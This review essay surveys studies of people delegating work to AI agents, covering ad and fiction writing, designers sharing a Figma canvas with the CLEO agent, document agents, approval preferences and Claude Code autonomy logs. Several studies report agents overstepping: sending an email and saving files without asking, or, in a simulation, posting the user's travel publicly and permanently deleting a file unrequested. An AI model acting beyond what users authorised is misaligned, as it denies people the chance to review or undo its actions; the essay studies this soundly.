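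Feedback from the model improved the nonexperts' ads and made their content more like the experts'. Ghostwriting gave no significant benefit and made the experts' ads worse. Chen and Chan attribute the harm to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first version one sees. An expert who starts from the model's draft may not write the better ad she would have written on her own.

Hosanagar and Ahn (2024), in *Designing Human and Generative AI Collaboration*, found a similar drawback in fiction. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI and another the next day with ChatGPT 3.5, in one of three randomly assigned ways. Some students could only approve or reject what the model produced. Others came up with the idea and outline and left the drafting and editing to the model. The rest worked with it at every stage.

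Stories by students who could only approve or reject scored about a third of a point lower on a 7-point scale than stories from either of the other groups, and the drop was largest for stronger writers. Giving up the planning didn't save significant time. The stories also grew more alike as the model's role grew. Their average similarity was 0.65 without AI, 0.71 when students planned alone, 0.74 when they shared every stage and 0.78 when they could only approve or reject.

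These results came from weak models, and the ad experiment used GPT-4o and DALL-E 3, which have also long been superseded. Ju and Aral's companion paper, *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration*, analyzes the same 7,266 ads from the human-AI teams, so it doesn't test newer models. The closest newer checks are experiments on stories and product pitches.

In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed stories along a chain of six stages: a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. Each contributor saw the writing prompt and the previous stage's output. In some chains, either humans or AI did everything. In others, humans took a single role, such as planning, and AI did the rest.

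Human raters found stories from all-AI chains more creative than those from all-human chains, so giving the whole job to the model no longer lowered the ratings. The AI stories were still less diverse, though. When a human wrote the plan, the stories became more diverse and stayed as creative as the all-AI ones. Human revising also made the stories more diverse, but less creative. Human drafting or reviewing changed diversity much less.

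A likely reason is that AI contributors tended to keep and elaborate whatever they received, while humans more often removed or replaced it. So an unusual idea in the plan had a good chance of surviving to the end. The experiment had only 22 to 24 complete chains for each role, so the exact ranking of roles is uncertain. Still, it supports letting people brainstorm by themselves before the agent starts writing, which Ju and Aral suggest but did not test.

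People can also recover some variety later if they have a reason to. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) asked 200 people to write short stories and 400 to write pitches for a digital camera. They randomly assigned access to GPT-5 mini and whether bonuses rewarded originality or technical quality. Most people with access asked the model for at least one complete draft, and these drafts were very similar, with many of the stories beginning with someone waking up.

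People rarely submitted those drafts unchanged. After they had edited them and asked for changes, much of the variety returned, although on most measures the texts were still more alike than those written without AI. Rewarding originality made the AI-assisted camera pitches more diverse but modestly reduced their technical quality. The effect on the diversity of stories was in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant. People paid for originality kept using the AI but copied less of its text word for word.

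Ju and Aral awarded prizes for the number and quality of ads, so their participants had little reason to avoid sounding like everyone else. Some of the similarity between the ads may therefore come from the incentives and would shrink if originality were rewarded. Jo and Raghavan assigned the reward but let people respond as they liked, so their results don't show how much of the recovered variety came from copying less.

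### Requiring employees to let the AI draft

Few of these participants were doing their usual jobs. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) tested a required division of work on 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. The researchers all work for Microsoft, which makes Copilot, the AI assistant used in the study. Pairs of employees had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the company.

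The 97 pairs in the morning session could use Copilot however they liked. The 97 pairs in the afternoon session had to discuss the plan on a video call and then have Copilot write the first draft from the transcript. GPT-4o-mini graded the plans out of 22. The morning plans averaged 15.63 and the afternoon plans 10.68. Twenty-six of the afternoon pairs produced no plan, compared with 4 of the morning pairs.

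The missing plans could distort the comparison if the pairs who failed to finish were unusually strong or weak, so Farach and colleagues repeated it without some of the morning plans. The gap was 3.3 points when they dropped about the best quarter and 7.0 when they dropped about the worst quarter instead. The grader also favored long documents, and the morning plans averaged 740 words, compared with 454 for the others. Adjusting for length also leaves a gap of 3.3 points, but this may be overcautious, because a pair that ran out of time would write a shorter and worse plan.

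The cause of the gap is less clear. Many of the afternoon pairs couldn't follow the instructions. Among those that produced a plan and answered questions about how they had worked, 22 pairs used Copilot together as instructed and averaged 12.5 points, while 23 couldn't meet at all and averaged 12.3. If letting Copilot write the draft caused the gap, the pairs who never met should have scored higher. Their low scores suggest that losing time trying to connect lowered scores more, or that something else went wrong in the afternoon.

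The second task of the day offers weak evidence against the idea that people generally did worse in the afternoon. Each employee wrote a document alone, and the afternoon group first had training that presented Copilot as a "thought partner." The afternoon group averaged 18.1 out of 20, compared with 17.3 for the morning group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence is weak because about two-thirds of all the documents got full marks, which would hide a moderate drop in quality, and because 55% of the afternoon group handed in nothing, compared with 37% of the morning group.

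## Designers and writers working alongside an agent: when they watch, instruct or take over

People with an agent typed less in the advertisement experiment, but its log did not record why. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, got closer to the reasons by watching professional designers share a canvas with an agent in Figma, a program for laying out websites and apps. The designers spoke their requests and could click on an element while saying what to do with it. The agent worked in small visible steps, such as drawing a frame or adding a shadow, and a character on the canvas showed where it was working.

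In the first of two studies, ten designers each built one section of a webpage in 15 minutes and then a whole page in 25. Seeing the agent's steps made most of them want to join in, either to copy a half-finished element into their own design or to fix something by hand to show the agent what they meant. One said, "I wanted to just jump in and show it."

But the agent could not identify who had changed the canvas, so it sometimes misinterpreted or reversed a designer's edit. Designers who ran into this stopped intervening while the agent worked and saved their ideas for the interview afterwards.

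Giving up on manual edits can be sensible when the agent often undoes them. If moving a button by hand takes 20 seconds, the agent undoes a fraction q of such edits, and the designer repeats hers until the agent leaves it in place, editing takes 20/(1 − q) seconds on average. If describing the move takes 35 seconds, it is quicker than editing once the agent undoes more than about 43% of edits, assuming the agent understands the description.

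Six of the ten designers said they were reluctant to interrupt the agent partly because of their experience with other agents. They feared that a change midway would derail the work. Someone reading a log of these sessions could easily mistake the lack of interruptions for trust.

### How CLEO tells the edits apart

Son and colleagues then built a second agent, CLEO, that tracks who changed what. After being idle, CLEO compares the canvas with how it left it and attributes any difference to the designer. While CLEO is working, the designer may be changing the canvas too, so after each step CLEO compares the canvas with what its own tools reported. If CLEO set the gap between two cards to 24 pixels and the gap is now 32, the designer changed it. CLEO is instructed not to delete or reverse such a change unless the designer asks.

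CLEO then keeps its plan unless the designer's action clearly conflicts with the overall direction or she has given a new spoken instruction. If the plan is to build a photo gallery, for example, widening a gap wouldn't change it, but replacing the photos with a list of text links might.

CLEO gets detailed information only about the outer layer of elements on the page, so it can miss an edit deep inside a group. Its prompts also tell it to preserve an edit, but not to copy the edit elsewhere. If a designer widens the space between two elements as an example, CLEO may keep that change but leave all the other spaces as they were. Son and colleagues recommend that future agents work out whether an edit is meant for one spot or for every similar element.

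An agent that preserves every edit a user makes will also preserve the user's mistakes. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in programming by having a simulated user add code that conflicted with the task while an agent was fixing a bug. Across nine models, the share of tasks solved fell by 7.7 percentage points on average. Harmless edits made practically no difference to the seven models tested with them, so interruption alone wasn't the problem. In 63.3% of the cases where an agent failed a task it had solved undisturbed, it had left the conflicting code in place.

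The two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, lost less than two points, but lost 10 and 8 points on a set of 25 longer tasks. CLEO's rule probably suits design better than programming, because a wider gap is rarely wrong in the way broken code is.

Figma now has its own agent on the shared canvas (heise online, *Figma expands screen design app with AI agent*). It left beta on October 6, 2026, according to McSaveney's *Figma's AI agent is live, what NZ website buyers should ask* (2026). In *My experience with Figma Agent*, one designer, Prykhodko, reports that it builds on manual edits and doesn't reverse them. If that is typical, the problem that discouraged the ten designers may already be less common, though people who remember older agents could stay cautious for a while.

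### What designers did while CLEO worked

Twelve designers with an average of 4.2 years of experience used CLEO in the second study. After a warm-up, they spent 30 minutes filling in an empty section of a portfolio site and 40 minutes designing a page for a startup. The researchers logged and filmed the work and divided it into 255 turns, each lasting from a request until the agent finished. After a day's break, the designers watched the clips and explained what they had been doing and why.

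| Behavior | What the designer did | Turns | Share of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Left the agent alone and did something else | 177 | 69.4% |
| Watching | Followed the agent's work without intervening | 179 | 70.2% |
| Working concurrently | Edited, copied or took over part of the work while the agent continued | 86 | 33.7% |
| Instructing | Gave further guidance or a new task | 68 | 26.7% |
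| Stopping | Ended the agent's work early | 18 | 7.1% |

The shares add up to 207% because one turn can include several behaviors. A designer who watches for a few seconds, fixes a heading and goes back to her own work counts in three rows. Designers were hands-off throughout only 76 turns (29.8%) and watched throughout 36 (14.1%). In 115 turns (45%), they worked concurrently with the agent, instructed it or stopped it.

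Many designers both instructed the agent and worked on the canvas alongside it, doing both in 45 of the 68 turns that included an instruction. In 54 of the 86 turns in which they worked alongside the agent, they also had a hands-off period. Periods of any length count, so the table can't show how designers divided their time.

Working concurrently includes more than direct editing. Designers might edit the same element as the agent, complete a subtask it hasn't reached or change something to show what they want. They might also copy a finished part to use elsewhere, or duplicate the whole unfinished design to develop separately. Son and colleagues don't give separate shares for these activities, so designers may have edited the agent's work in far fewer than the 33.7% of turns counted as concurrent work.

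Programmers using a coding agent in *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) stopped it more often than CLEO's users did. They cut off 39% of responses in which the agent took more than three actions, and 9% of those with three or fewer. One programmer was uneasy about edits when "I can't track exactly what and where." CLEO's visible steps may have prevented some of that unease, and its users could correct it without stopping it. These differences could plausibly explain why they stopped it less often, but the people and tasks also differed.

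### What made them step in

Son and colleagues identified six triggers, meaning reasons to stop just watching and do something.

| Trigger | Response | Share of turns |
|---|---|---|
| The unfinished work gives the designer a new idea | Work concurrently | 4.3% |
| She wants to see or use a result early | Work concurrently | 14.5% |
| The design is ready for fine detail | Work concurrently | 9.8% |
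| The agent has taken the request in a valid but unintended way | Work concurrently, instruct or stop | 10.6% |
| The quality falls below what she will accept | Work concurrently, instruct or stop | 15.3% |
| She thinks of a new task for the agent | Instruct or stop | 15.3% |

Misunderstandings and poor quality make up 37% of the triggers in the table, counting each trigger once per turn, so designers usually stepped in for reasons other than a failure by the agent. Stepping in is therefore poor evidence of distrust. For example, a designer may work concurrently with the agent to copy a half-finished header she likes or to redo one she dislikes.

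Son and colleagues expect better agents to need fewer corrections, but they think people will still discover preferences and find uses for unfinished work. That seems right for agents that take a while. If an agent finishes a whole page almost at once, the designer can only review the result. The study didn't vary the agent's speed or ability, so it can't show how fast or capable an agent would have to be for that to happen.

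Four factors influence which response a designer chooses once something has triggered one. The first is whether she has a mental model of the agent, meaning an idea of how well it can do this kind of task. Designers without a mental model watched, often until the agent finished. Even when something went wrong, they held back to see how well it would manage.

What a designer does also depends on how important her own work is. Designers with something much more important to do left the agent alone, those with work of similar importance tended to give spoken instructions, and those with nothing else to do joined in. The other factors are whether she finds it easier to show or to explain what she wants, and which approach she expects to succeed. Designers stopped the agent when they didn't know how to correct it or thought the task was beyond it.

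### One spacing problem, step by step

Son and colleagues combined the triggers and factors into a decision model, a flowchart that a designer can go through several times in one turn. Three of the twelve designers preferred to adjust details such as spacing by hand because describing them was harder. Suppose one of them asks CLEO to fill the empty section of the portfolio site with three project cards.

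1. She has seen CLEO build cards before, so she has a mental model and doesn't need to watch from the start.
2. She is choosing photos for the next section, which matters more to her at the moment, so she goes hands-off.
3. With the photos nearly done, her own work becomes less pressing and she starts watching the agent.
4. She notices that the cards sit closer together than those in the section above. The design is ready for fine detail, which is a trigger.
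5. She has nothing else to do, finds dragging easier than explaining, and expects CLEO to cope with the edit. She widens the gap from 24 pixels to 32.
6. CLEO attributes the change to her, keeps its plan and starts on the captions. She returns to her photos.

This turn counts as hands-off, watching and working concurrently, a combination that occurred in 22 of the 255 turns. If the photos had still needed some of her attention, she might have asked aloud for wider gaps. If she had doubted that CLEO could lay out cards at all, she would probably have stopped it.

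She might also have noticed the narrow gap and left it. Four designers sometimes did nothing after a trigger because they had their own work to do and found correcting the agent a burden. In those turns, the log contains no correction even though the designer saw something she wanted to change.

People can also combine showing and telling. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), people could select cells and type an instruction that applied only to them. These instructions were significantly shorter than the ones people wrote when they prompted the agent again from scratch, and participants felt more in control. Participants in *DocuTeam* (2026), who worked on documents with several agents, wanted to be able to choose between joining the agents' discussion and just pointing at the relevant part of the document.

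The decision model also helps explain why hands-off work is hard to interpret. A designer who doesn't know what the agent can do watches it first, so leaving it alone suggests that she has some idea of what to expect. But she may expect mediocre cards and still leave CLEO to make them because her work on the photos is urgent. In the model, a designer who is confident in the agent but has no pressing work of her own keeps watching. Son and colleagues warn that a shift to hands-off work may reflect competing priorities rather than approval.

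Watching is just as ambiguous. A designer may watch because she is still learning what the agent can do, or because she has nothing else to do. Two designers watched so they could time their own work and have both halves of the design ready together.

The flowchart fits the 255 turns partly because the researchers revised it until it did, and they haven't tested it on other designers. People explained their behavior within two days, with a video to prompt them, and some may have given a sensible reason for something they did without thinking. The most active designer contributed 33 turns and the least active only 12, so the percentages are weighted toward the habits of a few people. I would trust the list of reasons more than the percentages.

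CLEO's better handling of edits may well have made designers more willing to edit, but the two studies don't show how much. The second study had different designers and longer sessions, and CLEO had also gained a stop button and the ability to take new instructions while working. Son and colleagues don't report how often the first ten designers edited, so we can't compare their rate with the 33.7%. A fair test would give two groups the same agent but let it reverse edits in only one group.

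### Writers who preferred to call the agent themselves

Designers using CLEO had to keep up with an agent that changed the canvas as they worked. The agents in *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek, 2026) never edit the text directly, which removes that difficulty. They reply in margin comments, and a person decides whether to insert the suggested text, replace the original with it or ignore it.

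Thirty people in 14 teams, mostly university staff and students, used the editor for a week to work on a project of their own or an essay. They could tag an agent in a comment on a passage or write a reusable task for the whole document. These tasks ran when someone pressed a button or automatically, for instance every five minutes or when everyone had gone offline. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

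Only 7 of the 67 reusable tasks had an automatic trigger. Participants said they preferred to start the agent themselves because a tagged agent leaves one reply where the writer is already looking, while a task for the whole document can scatter comments throughout it. Some also missed the results of automatic tasks because nothing told them the agent had finished.

Some writers also worried about losing control. One hated the idea of an agent "doing stuff when I was not there," and another said people are always afraid that something will change in their documents. These agents couldn't change the document without a person's approval, so that fear must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from other tools, as with the designers who were reluctant to interrupt. Seven of the 30 participants said they didn't feel in control of the text, even though every insertion needed a click.

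Automatic triggers had some uses. One writer set an agent to summarize the document whenever the whole team was offline, and read the recap after logging back in. Two participants wanted agents to take more initiative. The others might want that too with a better model or after using the agents for more than a week, since they mostly complained about long-winded replies and too many comments.

Writers accepted 136 suggestions that agents made in reply to a person's comment, and only 16 from comments that agents had opened themselves. Agents also opened comments when someone ran a whole-document task by hand, so a person had requested at least some of the help that went unused. The gap may therefore reflect where suggestions appeared as much as a preference for help that people ask for. A reply on the passage a writer has just selected is easier to judge than one of a dozen comments on other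 pages.

Participants disagreed about how many agents a team needs. Twenty gave reasons for having several, such as getting a reviewer's or professor's view, and 14 gave reasons for having just one, mainly because setting up more takes effort. Some gave reasons for both. They most often described their agents as advisors, and less often as assistants, co-authors or editors.

Teams treated the agents as personal tools that others could use but mostly shouldn't rewrite. Anyone could edit an agent's profile, the description of the role it should play, but in 10 of the 11 recorded edits, people were changing their own agent's profile. One writer saw a teammate's agents as an extension of that teammate, and said of using his own, "this is still me." In all but one team, the members already knew each other, which may have made them more careful about such boundaries or more relaxed about borrowing.

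Anyone on the team could act on the agent's suggestions. Of the 136 accepted replies, 48 were added to the text by someone other than the person who had asked for them. People accepted replies to their own comments after about two minutes on average and replies to a teammate's comments after about an hour, though a few very long delays raise the second average. Because one person may delegate a paragraph and another may decide to rely on the result, acceptance can't show how much the person who asked trusted the agent.

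## Which tasks people are willing to hand over

People who share a document with an agent can usually undo what it does. An agent that can also send email, delete files or spend money may do things that nobody can undo, so people may hand over some tasks more readily than others. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) tested this in *Assistant or Actor?* with 20 computer science undergraduates. Each student completed five errands with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can read and write files, browse the web, run commands and send messages.

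The students used a test email account and folders of made-up documents. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used an agent that could do so many things. After each errand they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven questions, including how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

| Errand | Stakes (researchers' label) | Reversible (researchers' label) | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
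|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | Yes | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | No | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | Moderate | Yes | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Yes | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Pick the right version of an assignment to submit | High | No | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

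The email and the internship recommendation are labeled as having the same stakes, but students trusted the agent much less with the email and had a much stronger preference for it to ask first. They could ignore a recommendation they disliked, whereas the email went out as soon as the agent had written it.

Pochampally and colleagues conclude that high stakes alone don't make people withdraw trust. The assignment check, in the last row of the table, had the highest stakes of the five tasks, but its trust rating was ordinary and people's wish for approval was the lowest. They argue that people more likely withdraw trust because an action is irreversible and others can see it.

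### How much reversibility explains

The argument rests on a single errand, the email. The wish for approval was between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four. Unlike the others, the email involved a professor's opinion of the student and the agent gave no preview. It also had the lowest success rating. Everyone did the errands in the same order, with the email second, so it was probably the first time many of them had seen the agent do something outside the chat and the folder. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary these features independently.

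The assignment check is also a weak test of whether stakes matter. Submitting the wrong file would be serious and hard to undo, but the agent only named a file, which the student could take time to check before submitting it. The email may have stood out just because it was the only errand in which the agent itself could do much harm.

Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, come closer to isolating the effect of reversibility. Fifteen people played shoppers whose agent had found a product, and decided whether the agent could buy it without asking, had to ask first, or could not buy it at all. The researchers kept the product and the request the same and changed one detail at a time, such as replacing a 30-day return policy with a final sale. People were more cautious when the sale was final, and they agreed more about reversibility than about any other factor.

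But even when an item could be returned, suited the shopper, had good reviews on the point that mattered and cost a normal amount, people withheld automatic purchase in 37 of 63 answers. In 33 of those, they wanted the agent to ask first. People also differed in the limits they set. A statistical model fitted to one person's answers predicted that person's other answers better than a model fitted to everyone else's. The panel was small and included two of the researchers, but the main results held without those two.

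Visibility to other people looks less important in a simulation Yan (2026) reports in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. Participants supervised an agent through a made-up day in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. The 78 people in two of the three groups had to approve or deny each of those seven actions.

| Unrequested action | Approved by |
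|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 86% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 38% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 36% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 26% |

The phone call and the public post both reach other people, and neither can be fully taken back. Yet people were more than three times as likely to approve the call as the post, presumably because a needless call to an airport does no harm, while a post can tell burglars that a house is empty. They approved the permanent deletion about as often as reading bank records, even though reading the records changes nothing. These actions differ in other ways too, and nobody loses anything in a simulated deletion.

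Together, the three studies suggest that reversibility is better treated as part of the stakes than as a separate factor. A mistake does more harm if nobody can undo it, so irreversibility raises L in the cost inequality, the loss from a flaw that checking misses. If the mistake would be trivial anyway, as with the airport call, being able to undo it hardly matters.

Programmers make similar distinctions. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permission requests they get from coding agents. Participants were generally comfortable granting limited, low-risk access, but were stricter about sensitive data, destructive actions and anything outside the task they had set.

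### Delegation regret

Pochampally and colleagues use the term *delegation regret* for dissatisfaction with an action the user had not authorized, even when the result was good. In the schedule errand, for example, the agent produced a useful plan but also saved it as a file without mentioning it, and 8 of the 20 students wrote that the file had surprised them.

Students reacted more strongly to the email. All 20 commented that the agent had sent it without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. But the errand was to write and send an email, so in a sense they had authorized it. One student admitted telling the agent to send the message but still thought it should have waited, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context."

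Some of the displeasure may have been about the email itself, given its low success rating. The averages and standard deviations limit how much this can explain. They imply that 16 of the 20 students gave the top score for wanting approval and at least 8 rated the errand's success at 4 or 5, so at least 4 must have done both. The combination does exist, but it could be much less common than the researchers suggest.

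Each student also had only one email to send, so the study can't show whether delegation regret makes people delegate less. The regret would be easy to miss in a log, which would show that the agent did all the writing and the student corrected nothing. That would look like confidence in the agent, but the student had no chance to correct anything. Previews would give students that chance, and 15 of the 20 asked for better ones.

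### Forty-five uses in nine areas of life

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) studied a much wider range of tasks. They described 45 uses of an AI agent, from booking travel to journaling, to 289 US adults who had all used AI before. Each person rated nine uses, one drawn at random from each area of life, for a total of 2,601 ratings.

In the main question, people rated how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount"). Travel had the highest average at 2.40, followed by communication at 2.37, and mental health and emotional support had the lowest at 1.51. The other six areas, including household management, work and medicine, averaged between 1.93 and 2.26. Most answers fell between the extremes, with 16% "none" and 15% "the entire amount." Personal finance divided people more than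 most areas, with 19% wanting AI to do none of the task and 17% wanting it to do all of it.

The researchers then estimated how each of a person's other answers related to the wish for automation, holding the rest constant.

| Factor | Difference in the wish for automation |
|---|---|
| Trust in the agent, per point | +0.47 |
| Wanting the AI to lead in a human-AI team, per point | +0.20 |
| Having used AI for this task before | +0.16 |
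| Expecting to save money, per point | +0.07 |
| Worry that life would become less fulfilling, per point | −0.08 |
| Privacy concern, per point | 0.00 (not significant) |

Trust has by far the largest coefficient. People rated their trust in the agent 0.83 points higher for travel than for mental health. At 0.47 per point of trust, that would account for 0.39 of the 0.89-point gap between the two areas, or a little under half. But the trust question, "how much do you trust an AI agent to complete this task for you?", is close to asking how much of the task you would give it. Someone who likes the idea may score both questions high, so part of the link may come from measuring the same attitude twice.

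People may still take privacy into account despite this result. The model compares people who trust the agent equally, so if worry about personal data lowers someone's trust in the agent, the estimate leaves that effect out. The same problem affects the survey's two questions about stakes, which asked how much a task matters for the person's own well-being and for that of people they care about. Neither predicted the wish for automation, but both could affect it by changing trust.

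Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want an agent to do a substantial part of the work while a human keeps the final say. One respondent wanted the agent to work "autonomously" but also wanted to "approve and review major changes." In 2,156 written answers about how the AI should do the task, about 66% asked for help or collaboration and 48% asked the AI to carry out the task itself, with 26% asking for both. Only 8.8% explicitly kept the right to review, approve or decide.

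The 8.8% is weak evidence that people generally want final authority, but it is probably a minimum, because the question didn't mention approval and many of the uses, such as making flashcards, involve nothing that needs it. When researchers offer "ask first" as an option, people often choose it, as most of the shoppers did in the study by Shimizu and colleagues.

### Asking to be asked, and then saying yes

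All these answers are stated preferences. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) points out that such preferences may not match the decisions people make while working. Yan recorded both preferences and decisions in the third group of the simulation. These 35 people first set standing rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They could set each rule to "allow," "ask" or "never," and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules.

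Under their rules, they then received 199 requests for actions that the user had never asked for, and they approved 133 (67%). They seem cautious in their rules but permissive in the log.

Both could be true of the same people. They may have wanted to look at each case and then found most of them harmless, or they may have stopped reading closely. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue. The three groups in the simulation faced the same seven unrequested actions, and the other two approved 40% and 46% of them. This makes it less likely that the actions were simply harmless, although the comparison isn't entirely fair because people who had chosen "never" for a category didn't get requests about it.

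### Simple tasks and the time people expect to save

Preferences and behavior also differ when very little is at stake. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered experiments with 2,691 people. The tasks took under five minutes by hand, and each had an easy and a harder version, such as naming one Olympic medalist or five. The AI was a GPT-4o chatbot below the answer box that couldn't fill in the box, so using it took more work than using an agent in a shared workspace would.

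In the first experiment, 498 people did four tasks each and could use the chatbot if they wanted. They used it on 47% of tasks. A separate group, asked how they would prefer to do the same tasks, chose AI for 33%. For the easy versions, the figures were 38% and 20%. Almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy," but 54% of the people given that task used the chatbot.

The gap is probably smaller than it looks. The two figures come from different people, and the second group stated a preference, which isn't quite a prediction. The researchers also counted even a single prompt as use, whatever its purpose. One participant had already done the task and asked the chatbot "Is Simone Biles an Olympic medalist?" only to check the answer.

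In the second experiment, one group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without AI, and the researchers timed 1,001 people randomly assigned to do them one way or the other.

| | Predicted (seconds) | Measured (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 99.0 | 93.7 |
| With AI | 43.3 | 86.2 |
| Time saved | 55.7 | 7.5 |

People were nearly right about how long they would take by hand, but using AI took twice as long as they expected. The 7.5 seconds saved by using AI could have been due to chance, and on the easy versions people with AI were 10 seconds slower. Writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average and dealing with the reply took 37.6, which together made up nearly all the time, so a faster model would hardly have helped.

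One of the easy tasks was to name the color you get by mixing white and black. The chatbot is very unlikely to get this wrong, so the terms for flaws drop out of the inequality. Handing the task over then saves time only if s + w + c < T, where s, w and c are the times for instructing, waiting and checking, and T is the time to do the task by hand. People with the chatbot took about 35 seconds longer, so s + w + c exceeded T by about that much. Checking a one-word reply probably takes less than the 37.6-second average for all tasks, so typing "gray" by hand might have been faster even for someone who barely glanced at the reply.

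Using the chatbot to write a five-sentence review of a water bottle saved 89 seconds. Asking for a review takes little longer than asking for a color, but writing one by hand takes far longer, so the chatbot saves much more time on the review. The people who used AI on the easy tasks may have been applying a habit that works well on bigger ones.

They may also have cared about saving effort. People assigned to use AI reported less effort than those who worked by hand, 1.74 against 2.36 on a seven-point scale, although the group that made the predictions had expected a bigger difference. Spending ten extra seconds to avoid thinking can be reasonable, especially for someone with many dull tasks.

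### How using AI leads to more use

The third experiment tested whether experience corrects these mistakes. The researchers had some of its 592 participants do two tasks with AI, others do two by hand, and a third group fill in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot.

People who had just used AI chose it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked by hand. The questionnaire group used it about as often as those who had worked by hand, which suggests that using AI increased later use and that working by hand did not reduce it. People who had used AI were also less inclined to agree that working by hand was faster, even though it usually was on these easy tasks.

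Yu and colleagues assigned the first two tasks at random, so their result is better evidence than the link between past use and the wish for automation in the survey of 45 uses. That link could also arise because people who like automation try it sooner. But the experiment covers only a few minutes, and participants told to use AI may have thought the researchers wanted them to keep using it. Some gave reasons that had little to do with how good the chatbot was. One carried on because they were "already using the chatbot," and another used it "because it was there." If this kind of inertia is common, a person can hand over more and more work during an afternoon without trusting the AI any more.

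## What product logs show about everyday use

An experiment that lasts a few minutes can't show whether this kind of inertia persists for months. Companies that sell AI agents can check, because their products log every session. The people in these logs are doing their own work and have reasons to care about the result. The logs also contain enough sessions to study behavior that occurs only once in a thousand times.

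People in product logs choose their own tasks, partners and settings, and stop using the product when they like, so beginners and long-time users may differ for reasons other than experience. Logs also don't record what users believed, and they often end when the agent delivers the work. An experimenter can give everyone the same brief, survey them and have strangers rate the results.

### Approvals, interruptions and working time

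Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A user types a request, and Claude Code reads files, edits them and runs commands until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts. Anthropic calls this stretch of work a turn. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user had changed the settings.

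| Measure | Definition | Figure | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | Share of sessions in which the user approves no actions by hand | About 20% for people with under 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions | Rises with experience |
| Interruptions | Share of turns in which the user breaks in while the agent is working | 5% at around 10 sessions, about 9% for experienced users | Rises with experience |
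| Uninterrupted work, typical turn | Median length of a turn | About 45 seconds | Roughly flat |
| Uninterrupted work, longest turns | Length that one turn in a thousand exceeds | Over 45 minutes in January 2026 | Up from under 25 minutes in about three months, then down somewhat |

These measures don't track who wrote the text, unlike the delegation share in the advertisement experiment. The length of a turn is also only a rough guide to delegation, because a better model may finish the same job sooner and a slow one may spend much of the time waiting. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses Claude Code records from the vendor's client companies, reports that one in a thousand turns lasted at least 94 minutes in spring 2026, including idle time. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

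### Why experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Experienced users give the agent more freedom and also interrupt it more often. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how they supervise. Someone who approves every step can reject a bad command before it runs, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she turns off the permission prompts, she has to watch the agent and interrupt when something goes wrong.

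The reasons people interrupt partly fit this explanation. In 32% of interruptions, they supplied missing technical information or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But people also stepped in when nothing had gone wrong, as the designers who used CLEO sometimes did. In 7% of interruptions they already had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves.

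Another possible explanation is that people who reach high session counts differ from those who don't. The experience figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them on February 18, 2026. Reaching 750 sessions in those five months takes an average of about five a day, so the most experienced group consists of very heavy users.

Suppose 80 out of 100 new users are cautious and approve automatically in 10% of their sessions, while the other 20 are bold and do so in 60%. The average is 20%. If all the bold users reach 750 sessions but only one in six of the cautious ones does, the average for those who remain is 40%, even though nobody has changed their behavior. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would remove this problem.

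If experienced users bring harder tasks, that could explain why they approve fewer actions by hand and interrupt more, without any change in how they supervise. Claude Code users interrupt more often on complex tasks. In other software that uses Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on complex ones.

Better models could explain why experienced users approve more actions automatically, since a user's 750th session usually comes months after her first, when newer models may be available. They explain less well why experienced users also interrupt more often, because we would expect a better agent to need fewer interruptions. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

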